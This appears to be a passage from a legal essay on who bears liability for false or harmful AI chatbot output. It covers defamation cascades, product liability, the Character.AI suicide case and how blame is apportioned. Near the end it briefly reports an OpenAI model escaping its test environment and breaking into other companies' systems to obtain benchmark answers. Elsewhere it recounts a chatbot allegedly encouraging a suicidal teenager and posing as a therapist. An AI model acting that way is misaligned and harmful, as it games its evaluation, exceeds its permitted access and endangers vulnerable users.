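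The English Defamation Act 2013 contains two partial cascades. One is section 10, which stops a court from hearing a claim against a bookseller, or anyone else who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue one of those three. An innocent bookseller normally no longer has to prove that he was unaware of the libel, because the court cannot hear the claim against him.

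Section 5 protects a website operator that shows it did not post the statement itself. The victim can defeat this defence by proving that they could not identify the poster, that they sent the operator a proper notice, and that the operator mishandled it. Under the regulations, the operator has 48 hours to contact the poster, who has five days to reply. If the poster does not reply, the operator must remove the post. If the poster defends it and supplies a name and address, the post stays up, and the operator passes on the details if the poster agrees. Otherwise the victim needs a court order to get them. Moderating posts does not defeat the defence.

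This procedure answers the worry in *Zeran*, the America Online case, that hosts would delete everything, because an author willing to be sued can keep a post online. It would also have helped Zeran himself, because the host removes a post if its anonymous author will not come forward. But it does little for a company whose chatbot wrote the libel, because the company cannot easily claim that somebody else posted it.

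### Three convictions for two comments

In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a candidate for the far-right Front National in the French city of Nîmes, used his public Facebook page to mock a political rival. Two people replied with comments that associated Muslims with drug dealing and prostitution in the city. The rival's partner complained, and one commenter deleted his post within a day. Sanchez asked people to be careful about what they wrote but left the remaining comments up for weeks. A court in Nîmes convicted the two commenters and Sanchez of inciting hatred. An appeal court reduced Sanchez's fine to €3,000.

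France had extended its cascade to broadcasting in 1982 and later to websites. The last person in the cascade is the "producer", and the courts gave Sanchez this role because he had opened his page to the public. Under a strict cascade he would have gone free, since the police had identified both commenters. In *Sanchez v France* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held by 13 votes to 4 that his conviction did not violate his freedom of expression. The judges stressed that he was a politician used to public debate and social media, and that the case arose during an election campaign. In their view, states may divide responsibility among everyone involved according to each person's situation.

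The decision is easier to defend as a rule about a person's own conduct than as a cascade. Sanchez controlled the page and had good reason to know what was on it, and the courts punished him for failing to delete the comments. But the decision removes the protection a cascade promises to people near the end of the list, who are supposed to be safe once the author has come forward. A cautious owner of a public page would now have to read the comments, as De Brouckère feared printers would have to read pamphlets.

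### Editors who were paid to go to prison

The German press law required the responsible editor to be a resident of Germany with full legal capacity and civil rights, but it did not require editorial skill. In the 1870s and 1880s Bismarck's government repeatedly prosecuted Catholic and then Social Democratic newspapers, and some of them began to list someone they could do without as responsible editor. Germans called him a *Sitzredakteur*, a sitting editor, because *sitzen* means both to sit and to be in prison. He drew a wage, served the sentence and then returned to his post or handed it to the next man, while the people who ran the paper kept producing it.

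French newspapers used straw managers in the same way. Émile Pouget's anarchist weekly *Le Père Peinard* had a succession of them in the early 1890s, and several went to prison. In the Weimar Republic, some extremist papers instead gave the post to a member of parliament, whom prosecutors could not charge without parliament's consent. Germany ended this in 1931 by barring anyone with such protection from holding it. In 1944 France required a publication's director to be the person who actually controlled it.

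Straw editors are a natural result of a list on which punishing one person is enough. If the newspaper can choose who stands at the top, it will choose the person it can most easily do without. In Bismarck's Germany, the practice kept opposition papers running under an unjust law. But a blackmailer's newspaper could hire a sitting editor too, which left its owner with no legal reason to stop. Sweden's requirement that the answerable person have real power over the content is the best legal answer, although a court must still find out who has that power.

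The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Public accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had shown only that the system had signalled a valve to close, not whether it had closed.

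In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been watching a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on a bored person to intervene within seconds after hours when nothing happened.

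The sitting editor, like Elish's operators, had formal responsibility much greater than his power. But he had agreed to take the blame and knew the consequences, whereas the operator often believes that the job is to prevent accidents.

Newsrooms that use AI can easily create modern sitting editors, people who take the legal blame for articles they don't control, particularly if they rely on human review to avoid the AI Act's labelling duty. Suppose a site produces 600 articles a day and employs one reviewer for eight hours. That leaves 48 seconds per article, enough to spot a garbled headline but not a false report of a conviction. If a cascade held the reviewer liable first, as the author or responsible editor, the company would have created a sitting editor, probably without meaning to.

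The *Chicago Sun-Times* gave a milder example in May 2025, when it published a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. He worked for the syndicate King Features, which supplied the supplement and later ended its relationship with him. Nobody sued, but a Belgian court would have held only Buscaglia liable, as the author, unless the others had made separate mistakes. He deserved much of the blame, though the syndicate and the newspaper had both passed the list on without noticing that most of the titles were invented.

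### When no human wrote the article

In 2016, Ombelet and two colleagues at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, asked how the cascade would treat automated journalism, meaning news stories that software composes with little or no human help. At the time, such software turned figures, such as match scores or company results, into prose. In March 2014, a *Los Angeles Times* program called Quakebot helped Ken Schwencke, the journalist who wrote it, publish a report of an earthquake three minutes after the ground shook. The researchers distinguish the developer of the software, the supplier of the data, the editor who chooses the data and supervises the program, and the publisher.

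They look for the author in copyright law. Belgian law recognises only human authors, and only for work that reflects their own creative choices, so the program cannot be one. That leaves three possibilities:

- A journalist who writes the program, as Schwencke did, is the author of its stories.
- An editor who selects the data and frames the questions may be the author if those choices are creative enough. No court had decided this.
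- If nobody qualifies, the story has no author and liability passes to the publisher.

In the last two cases the editor or publisher is still liable only for a fault, such as feeding the program unchecked figures. If the data were correct and the story was still false, the developer is liable, but also only for its own fault. Criminal liability is unlikely because Belgian defamation law requires malice, and few people set up a sports-report program intending to harm anyone. The researchers also infer from *Delfi*, the Estonian case about readers' comments, that deleting an error after publication will not be enough, so a person should check the data beforehand.

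Under this answer, an employee would be safer writing a lazy prompt than a thoughtful one. If an editor's instructions to the program are unoriginal, the text has no author, and the publisher normally pays for the editor's slight mistakes. If the instructions are original, the editor becomes the author and pays personally.

The trouble comes from using copyright law to identify the author. Copyright depends on whose creativity shaped the wording, because it determines who may sell the text, but what matters in libel is who decided to make the accusation. An editor who tells a program to describe a man as a thief has made an accusation, even if the instruction is unoriginal. If an editor writes a highly original prompt about a bank's history and the program invents a fraud conviction for the bank's director, the editor has not made that accusation.

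The advice to check the data also suits an earlier kind of software, which filled in sentences from a table and made errors mostly when the table was wrong. A language model can receive correct data and still add a crime that appears nowhere in them, so somebody must check the finished text.

The cascade may not apply to a chatbot's statements in the first place. Belgian courts define a press offence as the abusive expression of an opinion in a printed text that reaches the public. Rosoux, in *Brèves considérations sur l'obsolète notion de délit de presse*, summarises the requirement as "a creation of a thinking mind". She was commenting on the case of a journalist who had disclosed secret case files, which the Court of Cassation treated as bare facts rather than opinions. A chatbot's false statement that a man has a criminal record looks like a factual claim, and no mind formed it. If article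 25 does not cover the statement, the ordinary civil rules apply and the victim can sue the developer, deployer and publisher together.

In 2012 the Court of Cassation extended press offences to text on the internet, but it has refused to include spoken words and video. Article 25 might therefore apply if a news site's AI assistant displayed an accusation as text, but not if it read the same sentence aloud. A private answer to one user would probably fail the publicity test in either form.

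### An order for AI answers

Lawmakers could write a new cascade for AI, and the case for it would be strongest where a human supplies the accusation. Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot to improve a column accusing a minister of taking bribes, then publishes it under her own name. She is the author in every sense that mattered to the Congress of 1830. If her signature freed the AI company from liability, the company would have less reason to make its model refuse to help with harsh criticism of politicians.

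When an AI system invents an accusation, the user should not be the first person held liable, either under the cascade or under a modern version of the 1642 order on printers. Alain Strowel, a Belgian law professor, warned at the Senate colloquium that if the cascade covered online platforms, a platform could escape liability by identifying the person who had posted something. If an AI company could do the same, it would shift liability to a customer who, unlike the person who wrote the post, had not written the accusation.

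It is better to put the deployer first, for the same reason that French and Swedish law begins with the publisher. The deployer decides to offer the service, chooses the model and can withdraw an answer, and a victim usually knows its name. Under this rule, MacIsaac would have needed to identify only Google. Victims would benefit greatly from knowing whom to sue without first working out whether training, retrieval or the prompt caused the mistake.

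A cascade would weaken prevention, because only the developer can retrain the model, and victims would have no claim against a developer that came second to a solvent deployer, however badly it had built the model. The Belgian exception for a separate fault could partly solve this problem. A developer that ignored repeated reports of the same false accusation, or advertised a model as reliable after its own tests showed otherwise, would have done something comparable to the sensational advertising in the 2000 case. But every such exception brings back the inquiry into each party's conduct that the cascade was meant to avoid, and that courts already make when they divide a loss by degrees of fault.

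The order would also need a test of who can pay. Article 25 requires only that the author be known and live in the country. If a court awards a victim €200,000 against a deployer with €10,000 and no insurance, a Belgian-style cascade leaves the victim €190,000 short, however rich the developer is. A large company could also set up a small one to run its riskiest chatbot. Lawmakers could prevent this by shielding the developer only when the deployer has enough assets or insurance to meet the claim, and by holding a company liable for any deployer it controls.

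When the deployer of an open-weight model is anonymous, the same question arises that the Congress faced over the vanished author. The next person on the list would be the developer, who may never have heard of the service and cannot switch it off. Section 10 of the English Act suggests a more careful approach. A judge could first ask whether suing the deployer was practicable, and then require proof that the developer had itself been careless, instead of making it liable only because nobody else was available.

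## When words are treated as a product

MacIsaac lost a concert because other people believed a false statement about him. A false statement can also harm a reader who believes it, for example by leading him to eat a poisonous mushroom or take the wrong dose of medicine. Libel law does not help that reader, because the text was not about him. He has to show that somebody owed him a duty to get the facts right or that the text was a defective product.

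Under product liability, the firms that make and sell an item must pay when a defect injures somebody. American courts adopted strict liability for products in the 1960s. A plaintiff can claim that one item was made wrong, that the whole design was unsafe, or that the maker left out a necessary warning. Many states, however, now judge design and warning claims by something close to reasonable care. The usual argument for strict liability is that a buyer cannot inspect a car's brakes, while the manufacturer can test them, insure itself and add the cost to the price.

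Judges developed product liability rules for objects such as tyres and insecticides. In 1975 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission was asked to act on science textbooks with poor safety instructions. It replied that it could regulate a book's sharp edges but not its contents. Courts have mostly made the same distinction.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

In 1988 two people went mushroom hunting with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, cooked and ate what they picked, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit rejected all their claims in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

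Judge Sneed distinguished the paper and print of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. He noted that the standard summary of American tort law listed only physical items as examples of products. He reasoned that strict liability may discourage some inventions and that society accepts that loss. But if writers had to pay for every injury caused by a mistake, he argued, some would stop writing about how to cut trees or keep bees. Sneed preferred to accept the risks of letting ideas circulate freely.

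The mushroom hunters proposed a narrower rule covering only books of instructions for dangerous physical activities. Sneed replied that nobody could draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because judges make harder distinctions than that, and a field guide to edible mushrooms would clearly fall under the proposed rule.

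The court also held that Putnam was not negligent, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. A publisher can take on that duty, as the magazine *Good Housekeeping* did when it examined products and gave them its seal. Sneed saw no need for Putnam to warn readers that it had not checked the text, since nobody was entitled to assume that it had.

The plaintiffs' best comparison was with flight charts. By 1985 American courts had repeatedly held that charts published by Jeppesen, a company that supplies pilots, were products. In one case, an airliner had hit a hill near Las Vegas in 1964, killing all 29 people on board. Every figure on the chart was correct, but it showed the approach in two drawings that seemed to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a cargo plane had hit a mountain in Alaska,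 and the fault lay in an approach procedure that the US government had designed and Jeppesen had turned into a chart. The Ninth Circuit still held Jeppesen liable, as it would a manufacturer that had used a supplier's faulty part.

Sneed compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. He added that software might also be like a compass when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. The remark did not affect the outcome of the case, but it suggests that a program's output can be treated as a product.

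The distinction between compass and book fits the facts poorly. Someone who compares a mushroom with a picture and then eats it uses the guide much as a pilot uses a chart. Three other differences explain the results better. A pilot descending through cloud has no time to consult a second source. Jeppesen drew its charts, while Putnam had only imported a book. Strict liability for charts also threatens few authors, because few people publish them. On these points, an AI system that converts a table of drug doses into instructions for one patient looks more like Jeppesen than Putnam, although its user often has time to check.

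### A radio contest and a murder manual

American courts have sometimes held speakers liable for physical harm without calling their words a product. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station owned by RKO General sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car, announced where he was heading, and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers chasing him on a freeway at up to 80 miles an hour forced another car off the road and killed its driver, Ronald Weirum. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station because it could have foreseen that young listeners would race. The court rejected RKO's free-speech defence because the case concerned the danger the contest had created, and the right to free speech did not allow the station to cause physical injury just because it did so with words.

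Sneed dismissed the comparison with *Weirum* in a footnote because a publisher of reference books does not urge its readers on through live broadcasts. A chatbot is closer to the radio station in that case on this point, because it responds to one person minute by minute and can encourage them to continue.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the defendant had published *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of them when he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, on the orders of Horn's former husband. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded for the sake of argument that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect such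 a publisher. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before trial, and withdrew the book.

No AI company would concede what Paladin did. A developer whose general-purpose model helps a murderer did not intend the murder, and would normally know less about him than Paladin had assumed about its customers. *Rice* therefore helps victims only in extreme cases. *Weirum* is more useful to them because it required only carelessness. Tone (2026), who writes for the American free-speech group FIRE, accepts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that repeated warnings about the same kind of help could make the next case more foreseeable, but argues that a court should still hesitate before giving the developer a duty to prevent it.

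### Hours instead of minutes

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain in a daily column by a member of a religious order. He advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

Her claim reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled in June 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product, according to the court's press release *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). Under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, a defect had to lie in something inherent in the product, such as its presentation or use. The judges regarded the advice as a service that the newspaper merely carried. The publisher, printer and author were therefore not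 strictly liable, though the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

*Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, finds the court's answer correct but not all of its arguments convincing. The weak argument is probably the one about what is inherent in a newspaper, since people buy newspapers for their content. The legislative history gave the judges a better reason. EU lawmakers had left services out of the 1985 directive, and a separate 1990 proposal on them never became law, so the legislature had declined to impose strict liability for advice. Unlike Sneed, the court did not need to rely on free speech, and it went further than he did by expressly exempting the author from strict liability as well.

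### Software, components and several liable firms

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products placed on the market or first used after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. An existing chatbot could come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it, even through a software update, because such a modification counts as a new release.

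Software is now expressly a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss or, in practice, for a damaged reputation, so the Directive would not help MacIsaac or the Air Canada passenger.

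Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a licensed model and puts its own name on it. The chatbot tells a customer the wrong dose and she ends up in hospital. The table sets out who might have to pay her.

| Party | When it is liable | A defence open to it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy, as maker of the finished system | The system is defective, even if the defect came from a component the pharmacy chose to integrate | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
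| The developer, as maker of a component | The model is defective and made the system defective | The fault lay in the pharmacy's design or in its instructions to the developer |
| A firm that substantially modifies the product without the maker's authority | The modified product is defective | The harm came from a part it did not change |
| The importer or EU representative of a foreign maker | The foreign maker's product or component is defective | The defect probably did not exist when the product was released, unless it came from software still under the maker's control |
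| A distributor | It cannot name a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | It did not supply the product |

The rule for distributors resembles the Commons' order of 1642 about naming authors. But the Directive applies the opposite of a cascade to the pharmacy and the developer. If both are liable, the customer may collect the whole sum from either, which is called joint and several liability. The firm that pays can then pursue the other. If the pharmacy is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay everything, provided that its model was defective. The firms cannot limit the customer's claim by contract, though a large manufacturer may agree not to pursue a small software supplier.

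The developer's main defence depends on what the pharmacy did with the model. A system prompt that told the chatbot never to mention a maximum dose would be part of the pharmacy's design, and the developer could avoid liability by proving that the prompt caused the harm. A court may reduce the customer's compensation if she was careless too, but not because a third person also contributed to the harm.

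The Directive also helps victims prove their case. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that the judge has ordered it to disclose, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. It may also have to presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes full proof excessively difficult. The company can rebut each presumption. These rules would help a claimant like Mark Walters, who lost his American libel suit partly for lack of evidence.

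### Is a chatbot's answer information?

The European Union states in the preamble to the Directive that information is not a product and that strict liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. An e-book with the horseradish mistake would therefore not be a defective product, just as the newspaper was not. But the preamble also lists AI systems among the software that can cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot's answer consists of words, but it also comes from running software.

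The preamble describes a navigation system's traffic data as a related service, which can count as a component of the system even though it consists of information. If incorrect data sent a driver the wrong way down a motorway, the driver could argue that the whole system was unsafe. The lawmakers therefore did not exclude every harm that information causes.

The horseradish column shows which chatbot errors might count as product defects. If the chatbot accurately repeats the newspaper's "hours", the mistake came from the column, and calling it a software defect would let a claimant use the chatbot to sue over the kind of content that the EU chose to exclude. If the column had correctly said "minutes" and the chatbot changed it to "hours", the software introduced the error, which looks like a malfunction. An answer invented without any source should also count as a malfunction, because the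 preamble makes manufacturers responsible if they design a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

This line leaves some cases unclear. A medical chatbot that relies on a newspaper column over a pharmacology handbook may have a defective method for choosing its sources, even if it copies the column accurately. Companies can also object that if every wrong answer is a malfunction, they have to insure against errors on every possible question. The test of legitimate expectations limits that risk. The public may expect a dosing app to be right almost every time, but not a general chatbot asked about an obscure herb. But a company could not rely on a warning alone, since the preamble states that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

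European courts will have to decide whether *Krone* still applies when a program writes the column, probably by asking the Court of Justice. The better answer is that the ruling applies to the column but not to mistakes the program adds.

### Character.AI and its supplier

The leading American case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character on the app Character.AI. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot engaged him in sexual roleplay, claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. She alleged that on his last night it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

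Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before leaving to start the company. Google later licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired them in a deal worth $2.7 billion according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes much of her reasoning and criticizes most of it. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report problems. Product claims could proceed over those features, but not over a fictional character's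 opinions.

Goldman thinks this division fails because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without describing what it says. He has a point, since a missing age check hurts nobody if the conversations are harmless. But a bar that serves a child without checking their age is still at fault, even though the drink causes the harm. The test works when a company could fix the alleged defect without changing what adults can read, but it works badly for a claim that the chatbot was too agreeable, because the company could fix that only by changing what the chatbot says.

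Goldman also argued that a missing age check could never be a defect, because the Constitution barred the government from requiring one. A month later the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a lot of sexual material, so his argument is now too broad.

Google resembled a developer whose model another company had built into its service, and Conway allowed two theories against it. The first treated Google as a component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google's engineers had built the original model and that the company had supplied computing power and played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's phrase "considerable level of involvement". The second theory was aiding and abetting. In 2021 Google had decided not to launch the chatbot, and employees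 had worried that users would read too much meaning into its output. At this early stage, Conway thought this supported an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

Goldman fears that any company that supplies a model would become strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The ruling does not go that far, because it relied on Google's alleged part in the integration. A developer that sells standard access to thousands of customers and helps none of them build their apps could easily distinguish its case from Google's, though it could still be liable if the model itself was defective. The aiding theory is weaker, because refusing to launch a product in 2021 shows caution about that version but reveals little about the one Setzer used.

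The case ended without a trial. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it and similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, partly because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that point (FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer, so its later victims could depend heavily on a claim against a supplier such as Google.

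Garcia's case also shows the value of access to evidence. She testified that her lawyers had seen her son's final words but she could not read them, because the company had claimed them as trade secrets. Under the new EU rules, a judge could protect such secrets with a closed hearing, and could presume a defect if the company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, while it fed users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped with suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common rules. The suits are at an early stage. Their marketing claims partly avoid the dispute over whether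 a chatbot's answer is a product, because a state can prove that a company misled customers about safety without proving that the answer is a product. Advertising also has less constitutional protection than a book.

### The free-speech defence and the replies to it

Lawyers for Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's suit. They compared its chatbots to characters in video games, whose speech American courts protect, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. The defence can rest on people's right to receive information, without giving rights to software. A jury that makes a company pay for supplying information uses state power to restrict that right. AEI adds that a chatbot's answers are new speech, so the case for protecting them does not depend on whether sorting other people's posts is an editorial choice.

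The company could cite a long run of failed lawsuits. Tone describes how a mother sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons after her son's suicide, and how other families sued over an Ozzy Osbourne song, the video games blamed for the Columbine school shooting, and a Netflix drama about a teenager who kills herself. In the Netflix case the family blamed the algorithm that recommended the series, but the court answered that "Without the content, there would be no claim." The defence can likewise argue that a claim about a chatbot's missing safety features depends on what the chatbot said.

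Tone mainly argues, much as Justice Brennan did about bookshops, that a company that had to pay for harmful answers would close whole subjects to everyone. He expects users to lose practical help first, such as how to identify a cavity or which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. Tone would also resist most negligence claims. He argues that an answer deserves protection if the same words would have it in a book or from a stranger, and cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the man had owed the visitor no duty.

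Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reported. One argument for her caution, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* relies on, is that a model strings words together by probability and intends to communicate nothing. This is the weakest reply to the defence, because a reader can learn from a text that nobody meant, and the companies deliberately shape how their systems answer. Goldman is right that the harder question is whose speech it is.

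Garcia had better replies. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, she argued that age checks and filters for obscene material are not speech, and that even if the chatbot's output was speech, a court should apply only intermediate scrutiny, which a rule can survive if it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. She told the Senate that an adult who had sent her son the same messages would be in prison. The comparison matters because Setzer was 14, and several of the defence's precedents assume a listener who can judge what he hears. The 1959 court, for example, spoke of "An adult in full possession of all his mental faculties".

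A book's author cannot know that a particular reader has become suicidal, but a chatbot receives the message in which a user says so, and the company can design it to respond with a helpline. Tone acknowledges that a chatbot replies to its users, and concedes that a court might treat coaching for a particular crime differently from general advice. The same reasoning should apply when a user has said that he might harm himself.

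The argument about closed subjects depends on whether companies can reduce harm in other ways. The bookseller in *Smith v. California* could only stock fewer books. A chatbot company can check a dose against a reference work, or tune a model to admit uncertainty, and still answer the question. Where such a fix exists, liability encourages accuracy more than refusing to answer. But companies sometimes restrict access instead. Character.AI eventually barred everyone under 18 from open-ended conversations, including teenagers it had never harmed.

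Strict liability would hold the company responsible whether or not a fix existed, while a negligence rule would take that into account. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence for general-purpose models, partly because much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that had to cover every loss would have too little reason to supply the model. He adds that product law is poorly suited to some of the riskiest situations, such as when a developer uses a model only inside the company. Negligence seems the better rule for advice in words, with strict liability for programs that people use like Sneed's compass, such as a dose calculator.

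Agents need less new law, because their output can be a command as well as advice. Tone cites an OpenAI model that escaped its internal test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to its benchmark. He accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with such damage, and a company would struggle to argue that the break-in was an exchange of ideas.

Ramakrishnan sees a serious drawback in any form of liability. A company that measures how often its chatbot recommends a lethal dose creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so it has a reason not to measure. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to make developers investigate such risks before anyone is hurt.

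## Dividing blame among several responsible parties

When a chatbot gives a false answer, the firm that trained the model, the firm that put it on a website and the person who passed the answer on may all have been careless. Apportionment means dividing the cost of compensating the victim among them. English judges long refused to do this. In *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), a man who had paid the whole of a judgment against himself and another wrongdoer sued the other for half and lost. A printer who paid for a newspaper's libel therefore had little chance of recovering a share from its owner until Parliament changed the rule in 1935.

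### One loss of $100,000

Suppose an airline's chatbot, which runs on a licensed model, falsely accuses a man of fraud. A user posts the answer online, and the man loses a contract worth $100,000. A jury finds the developer 30% at fault, the airline 50% and the user 20%.

Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the man must collect $30,000, $50,000 and $20,000 separately. If the airline is bankrupt, he loses half his compensation.

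Under joint and several liability, the EU's rule for defective products, the claimant may collect the full $100,000 from the airline, the developer or the user, and the three settle their shares afterwards. If the airline is bankrupt, many American courts divide its share among the remaining wrongdoers in proportion to their fault, so the developer owes $60,000 and the user $40,000.

Indemnity is a duty, usually under a contract, to cover somebody else's loss. If the airline has promised to indemnify the developer against claims over the chatbot, it must repay the developer's $30,000. The man never signed that contract, so it doesn't affect whom he can sue.

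| Rule | Developer bears | Airline bears | User bears | The man bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, everyone can pay | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate, airline bankrupt | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, everyone can pay | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, airline bankrupt | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Airline indemnifies developer, everyone can pay | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

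The man's own carelessness can also cost him money. Under comparative negligence, he receives $90,000 if he is 10% at fault. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few American states keep, he receives nothing. Many states have compromised by barring recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

Under joint and several liability, a rich company with 1% of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages if the other firm at fault is bankrupt. This is the usual complaint about the rule, but if the company pays less, the victim has to absorb the bankrupt firm's share, even though the company was at least somewhat careless. This defense of the rule is strongest when the victim did nothing to bring about the harm, as is normal in libel. MacIsaac, for example, had no part in the search that linked him to another man's crimes.

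### The share that jurors give to the software

None of these rules covers what jurors should do if they think the AI system itself was at fault. A court cannot order software to pay, so somebody else must bear its share of the liability. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated where that share goes.

They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them two of four short stories about accidental harm. In one, a family fell for a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. In another, a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from a chatbot. The others involved an editor whose use of AI leaked an unpublished manuscript and an AI agent that deleted a business's files. The experiment had three phases:

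1. The researchers explained what counts as legal fault: a lack of care without which the harm would not have happened, and whose consequences a person could have foreseen. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
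3. The researchers taught participants rules such as joint and several liability. Participants divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed it much more often in the stories about the manuscript and the deleted files, where the researchers had the deployer help cause the harm, than in those about the kidnapping and the diet. One participant put 65% of the blame for the deleted files on the agent and none on its deployer, saying that the deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

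This produced 97 valid answers in which the AI system had some of the blame. The researchers used two measures of what happened to that blame in phase 2. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI system's whole share while everyone else's stays the same. The deployer took on less than that in 71 of the 97 answers. The extra blame went to the user alone in 31 of them, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

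Their proportional measure assumes that the AI system's share simply disappears and the rest grow to fill the gap. If the AI system had a share of $a$ percent, a party with $s$ percent in phase 1 should end up with

$$\frac{100\,s}{100 - a}$$

By this standard the deployer fell short in 26 of 95 answers. The researchers left out two answers that put all the blame on the AI system, because these left nothing to rescale.

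Three participants who judged the manuscript story show the difference. In phase 1, all three gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. The table shows their answers in phase 2 and how much the victim of a $100,000 loss could collect if the user had no money.

| Phase 2 answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Collected, proportionate | Collected, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
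| Deployer takes the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Blame moves to victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

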